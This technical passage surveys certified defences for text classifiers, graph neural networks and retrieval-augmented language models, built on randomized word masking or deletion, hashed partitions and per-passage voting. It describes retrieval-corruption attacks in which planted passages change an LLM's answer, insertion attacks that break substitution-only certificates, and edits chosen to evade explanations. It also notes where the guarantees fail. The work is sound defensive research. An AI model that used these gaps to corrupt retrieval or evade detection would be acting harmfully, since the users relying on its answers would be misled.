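Exact verification works only for small networks, but a voting certificate does not depend on network size. Voting can therefore protect large language models and networks that classify graphs. The table shows typical ways to limit the influence of one altered feature.

| Data | One feature | What each vote uses | Votes that one altered feature can reach |
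|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A word | A random tenth of the words | About 10% |
| Graph | A link between two nodes | One of T groups of links | 1 of T |
| Retrieved documents | A passage | One passage | 1 per passage |

An image has a fixed number of pixels, but an attacker can add or remove words in a text, nodes in a graph or documents in a database. Certificates for these inputs therefore have to cover insertions and deletions as well as altered values.

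### Masking words at random

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RanMASK, which applies randomised ablation to text by replacing a fixed share of the words with a mask symbol. The paper uses the language models BERT and RoBERTa, which cope well with incomplete sentences because they learned to fill in masked words during pretraining. The attacker may replace a word with anything, including a synonym or a misspelling.

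The table shows results for identifying the topic of a news item (AG News) and deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST2).

| Words hidden | AG News accuracy | AG News median radius | SST2 accuracy | SST2 median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 89.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

Many words in a news item indicate its topic, so a few of them are usually enough to identify it. But the sentiment of a review may depend on a single word such as "love", which is missing from nine in ten copies when the method hides 90% of the words.

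RanMASK's medians are not strict worst-case guarantees. The ablation bound assumes that the winning label loses every copy that shows an altered word. Zeng and colleagues multiply this loss by β, the share of those copies that originally voted for the winning label. This is valid if β is known for the words the attacker picks, but they estimate β by averaging over random choices of words, and an attacker doesn't choose at random. They then replace the estimate with the label's overall vote share, which is nearly the same as that average.

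Suppose a text has six words, each copy shows two, and 12 of the 15 copies vote "positive". Each word appears in five copies. RanMASK's formula assumes that altering one word removes 80% of five votes, or four, from the label. That leaves "positive" with 8 of the 15 votes, so RanMASK certifies the prediction. But if all five copies that show "love" vote "positive", altering that word can flip all five votes, and "positive" then loses 7 to 8.

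For a typical AG News item of 38 words with four words visible, certifying against five altered words requires 94.6% of the votes under the ablation bound and 90.2% under RanMASK's formula. The reported medians may therefore be somewhat too high. No vote share could certify against six altered words in a text of this length.

### Why one inserted word breaks the certificate

Ablation's proof relies on the copies that hide all the altered features, because both the original and the altered input can produce them. If an attacker changes "a good film" to "a bad film", both texts can produce the copy "a ▢ film", where ▢ is a hidden word. If the attacker instead inserts a word to make "a very good film", every masked copy has four places rather than three, so none matches a copy of the original and the proof can't limit the change in the votes.

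*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) points out that a certificate covering only substitutions gives no guarantee if an attacker inserts even one word, and that published attacks do insert words.

Fixed groups of positions have the same problem. If three submodels each receive every third word, a word inserted at the beginning moves all the others into different groups and can change all three votes. Hashing each word to choose its group avoids this, because an inserted word then changes only one group. Replacing a word can still change two votes, as altering a training row can in deep partition aggregation.

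### Deleting words instead of masking them

CERT-ED deletes words at random and joins the remaining ones, so "a good film" and "a very good film" can both produce the copy "a film".

Suppose the method deletes each word independently with probability 0.9. If the attacker inserts a word, 90% of the new text's copies lack it, and those copies follow the same distribution as copies of the original. The inserted word can therefore influence only 10% of the votes. If the attacker removes a word, the argument works in reverse, because 90% of the original's copies lacked that word anyway. After r edits of any kind, the winning label with vote share p stays ahead of a rival with share q if

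p − q > 2(1 − 0.9ʳ).

This is the ablation condition with Δ = 1 − 0.9ʳ. If the vote is 90% to 10%, the condition certifies the prediction against any four insertions, removals or replacements. Separate formulas give a radius of 5 against an attacker who can only insert words and 15 against one who can only remove them.

The table gives each dataset's results at the best of three deletion rates. IMDB contains film reviews, SpamAssassin contains emails, and LUN and SatNews contain reliable and unreliable news. The largest possible radius follows from the formula for a unanimous vote.

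| Dataset | Words deleted | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| SpamAssassin | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

Huang and colleagues also tested RanMASK. Its medians matched CERT-ED's except on SatNews, where RanMASK's was 7 and CERT-ED's was 8. Where the medians are equal, CERT-ED gives the stronger guarantee, because its radius covers insertions and removals as well as replacements. CERT-ED was also about three times as fast, since it deletes words and so has shorter texts to classify.

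A large certified radius isn't always desirable for text. Inserting "not" into a short review can reverse its meaning, and a classifier certified against that edit is then guaranteed to give the wrong label. Huang and colleagues note that sentiment can depend on one adjective, while detecting fake news usually depends on the whole article. Their certificates are therefore more useful for news and spam than for short reviews.

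### Matching the deletion rate to the length

A deletion rate of 90% leaves about 100 words of a 1,000-word email but only five of a 50-word one. The long email could lose many more words and still be recognisable as spam. AdaptDel, by Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), therefore raises the rate with the length of the text. For a text of n words, the rate is the larger of a fixed minimum and 1 − k/n. In the SpamAssassin tests, the minimum was 90% and k was 23, so each copy of a 1,000-word email kept about 23 words.

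The proof is harder because inserting one word changes the length of the text, and therefore the deletion rate for every word. Even copies that lack the inserted word become slightly more or less likely. The proof compares the copies that both texts can produce and shows that the attack multiplies each copy's probability by a factor that depends only on the number of words kept. In the worst case, the winning label's votes come from the copies that the attack makes less likely. Finding this worst case is a version of the knapsack problem, which a simple rule solves closely enough to give a safe bound.

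The bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. The method therefore doesn't need to list every altered text. For six edits, it checks the 28 possible mixes of insertions, removals and replacements.

A second version, AdaptDel+, divides texts into groups by length and searches the training data for the best number of words to keep in each group. The table compares both versions with the fixed 90% rate of CERT-ED. Yelp contains customer reviews with one to five stars. A misclassified text counts as having a radius of 0.

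| Dataset | Accuracy: fixed rate | Accuracy: AdaptDel | Accuracy: AdaptDel+ | Mean radius: fixed rate | Mean radius: AdaptDel | Mean radius: AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.6% | 57.0% | 56.2% | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8% | 97.7% | 96.9% | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 |

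Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. On SpamAssassin, the increase corresponds to only about six more edits. Each extra edit multiplies the number of texts by roughly a million, because the attacker can choose among about 50,000 words and hundreds of positions.

Part of AdaptDel+'s gain comes from deleting more words overall. Raising AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 90% to 95% increased its mean radius on SpamAssassin from 6.25 to 11.58, close to AdaptDel+'s, with a slightly higher accuracy of 97.7%. Comparing AdaptDel with the fixed rate is the fairest way to measure the benefit of adapting to length, since both delete about 90% of the words in a text of average length. AdaptDel's mean radius was 14% to 32% larger than the fixed rate's.

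All these certificates are probabilistic, with α = 0.05, and use 5,000 copies of each text. On SpamAssassin, certification took 1.9 seconds per email for AdaptDel+, 3.3 for CERT-ED and 13.9 for RanMASK.

### Dividing the edges of a graph

A graph consists of nodes linked by edges. In a social network, the nodes might be accounts and the edges friendships, and each node may have features such as profile text. A graph neural network classifies nodes or whole graphs by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours, so one false edge can affect many nodes.

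*GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides a graph's edges among T subgraphs by hashing the ID numbers of each edge's two nodes. Each subgraph keeps all the nodes and their features but only its own edges. The same graph neural network labels every subgraph, and the most common label is the final prediction.

Adding or deleting an edge changes only the subgraph the hash assigns it to, so it can change at most one vote. The radius is therefore half the vote gap, rounded down, as in feature partition aggregation.

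To cover altered node features, GNNCert divides the nodes into groups in the same way and hides the features of all but one group. It can also combine the two divisions, so 10 groups of edges and 5 groups of node features give 50 subgraphs, one for each combination. An altered edge appears in 5 of them, and an altered node's features appear in 10. If the leading class has 45 votes to 5 and wins ties, up to 20 votes can change without reversing the result, so the prediction withstands four altered edges or two nodes with altered features. It also withstands two altered edges and one such node, which together reach at most 2 × 5 + 10 = 20 subgraphs.

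GNNCert uses one network for all the subgraphs, so poisoned training data could change every vote. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends the guarantee to poisoned training data. Its method divides each training graph with the same hash and trains a separate classifier on each group of subgraphs, much as feature partition aggregation trains a separate submodel on each group of columns.

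### Nodes with many edges

An attacker who creates a fake account can link it to thousands of others. If each edge counts separately, this one account can affect every subgraph. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) therefore proposes a second way to divide the graph, in which one altered node affects only one vote.

The defence replaces each edge between two nodes with two arrows, one in each direction. Information flows only in the direction of an arrow. The hash of a node's identification number determines which subgraph receives all the arrows leaving that node. A fake account can therefore influence other accounts in only one subgraph, however many links it has. In every other subgraph, it can receive information but can't pass any on.

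Altering an edge between nodes u and v changes two arrows, which may lie in different subgraphs, but this changes at most one vote for any node. If the subgraphs differ, the arrow from u to v affects only v in its subgraph, because v has no outgoing arrows there. The other arrow likewise affects only u.

In their benchmark tests, Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% for classifying nodes when an attacker alters 200 edges and nodes in total. For classifying whole graphs, which are usually much smaller, it was about 60% against 10 alterations. Counting edges alone gave similar percentages, but a fake account with 200 links then counts as 200 alterations, the whole allowance, whereas it counts as one under the second method. They also tested the method on an Amazon network with 2 million products and 51 million edges.

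The proof bounds an altered node's effect on other nodes. Every subgraph includes the features of the node being classified, so altering them could change every vote. The proof therefore doesn't cover a fake account that edits its own profile to avoid detection, although Li and Wang mention this attack as a motivation.

### One answer for each retrieved passage

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model passages from a search engine along with the user's question. The model usually reads them all in one prompt, so one planted passage can change the answer. An isolate-then-aggregate defence runs the model separately on each passage and combines the answers. Xiang and colleagues, whose earlier work includes PatchCleanser, proposed this approach in 2024 in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*.

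The feature here is a whole passage, and the attacker may rewrite every word of it. If the question has a fixed list of answers, the usual vote count applies. When ten passages support answer A over answer B by 8 to 2, A still wins if the attacker alters any two passages, or any three if ties go to A.

A planted passage can also push a genuine one off the list of ten. This counts as one replacement if the defence ignores the order of the passages. If it grouped them by rank, a planted passage in first place would shift all the others and could change every group, as an inserted word does in a text.

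The guarantee assumes a limit on how many of the ten passages the attacker controls. An attacker may try to exceed that limit by editing web pages so that they rank higher. *RobustMask* (2025) addresses this earlier ranking step by randomly masking words and ranking documents from many masked copies, so a few altered words have only a limited effect.

### What a certificate means for free text

Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so counting identical answers would miss the agreement between "Paris" from one passage and "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1951" from another. Xiang and colleagues' method can instead extract keywords from the separate answers, keep those that appear often enough, and have the model write the final answer from them.

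Suppose there are ten passages, the attacker can replace two, and the defence keeps any keyword that appears in at least three answers. The attacker can change a keyword's count by at most two.

| Keyword | Answers before the attack | Possible range after the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 6 | 4–8 | Always kept |
| 1951 | 4 | 2–6 | Kept or lost |
| Rome | 1 | 0–3 | Kept or excluded |
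| Any new keyword | 0 | 0–2 | Always excluded |

The model can therefore receive only four sets of keywords, depending on whether "1951" and "Rome" are included. The defender can run the model on all four, and if every answer names Paris, no attack on two passages can prevent the system from naming it.

The certificate guarantees that every answer the attacker can cause passes a chosen test, such as containing the right name or reaching a minimum score, though the exact wording may change. The model must always give the same answer to the same prompt, or the check would not cover later runs. The guarantee is also only as good as the test. For example, if the right answer is Paris, a test that only looks for the word "Paris" would still accept "Rome, not Paris".

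### Answers that need several passages

Isolation fails when no single passage contains the answer. Suppose a user asks which of two film directors is older, and each birth date appears in a different passage. A model that reads one passage at a time can't compare the dates. The same problem arises with the pair of columns whose exclusive-or determines the label.

Giving the model two passages at a time doesn't solve the problem. Ten passages form 45 pairs, and only one pair contains both dates. A planted passage appears in nine pairs, so it can produce nine false answers against one correct answer, even if the model gives no answer for the other pairs.

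Keywords help only if several passages repeat each fact. If a birth date appears in only one passage, a threshold of three discards it. Lowering the threshold to one would keep the date but would also let an attacker add any keyword by planting a single passage. If an attacker can replace the only passage that contains a necessary fact, no method of combining passages can both rely on that fact and guarantee that the system withstands the attack.

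Isolation also costs more computation, since ten passages need ten runs of the model and another to write the final answer.

### Finding the altered words

When an attack exceeds the certified radius and changes the outcome of a vote, the individual votes can still help to identify the altered features. Wang and Jia (2026) developed a score for this purpose in *EnsembleSHAP*. It works for any vote over random subsets of features, including votes on whether a prompt to a language model is harmful.

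Each copy that votes for the predicted label divides its vote equally among the e features it shows. A feature's score is the sum of its shares, divided by the total number of copies. The features' scores therefore add up to the fraction of copies that voted for the label.

Suppose a text has six words, each of 15 copies shows two of them, and the original vote is 10 to 5 for "genuine" over "spam". The attacker alters the first word, and all five copies that show it switch from "genuine" to "spam", so "spam" wins by 10 to 5. The altered word now appears in five votes for "spam", which gives it a score of 5/30, or 0.17. If the original spam votes were spread evenly over the other words, each of those appears in three votes for "spam" and scores 0.10, so the altered word ranks first.

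Some attackers try to change a prediction while keeping the altered words' scores low, so that the explanation looks innocent. With this score, the two aims conflict. Any votes that the new label gains must come from copies that show an altered word, and each such vote raises the score of at least one altered word. If r altered features raise the label's share from q to p, at least one of them must have a score of

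(p − q)/(re)

or more. In the example, this is (10/15 − 5/15)/2, or 0.17, which is exactly the altered word's score.

This bound guarantees detection only if the unaltered words score lower. Suppose four of the five original spam votes came from copies that showed the second word. That word would then also appear in five votes for "spam" and tie with the altered one. The bound also weakens as the attacker alters more words, because the altered words can share the gained votes. Wang and Jia prove a guarantee against such attacks, aiming to ensure that the highest-scoring features include altered ones.

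EnsembleSHAP computes the score from the votes already cast, so it needs no further runs of the base model and adds about 0.03 seconds. A general-purpose method might test 1,000 changed versions of a text, which would take a million runs at 1,000 votes per version.
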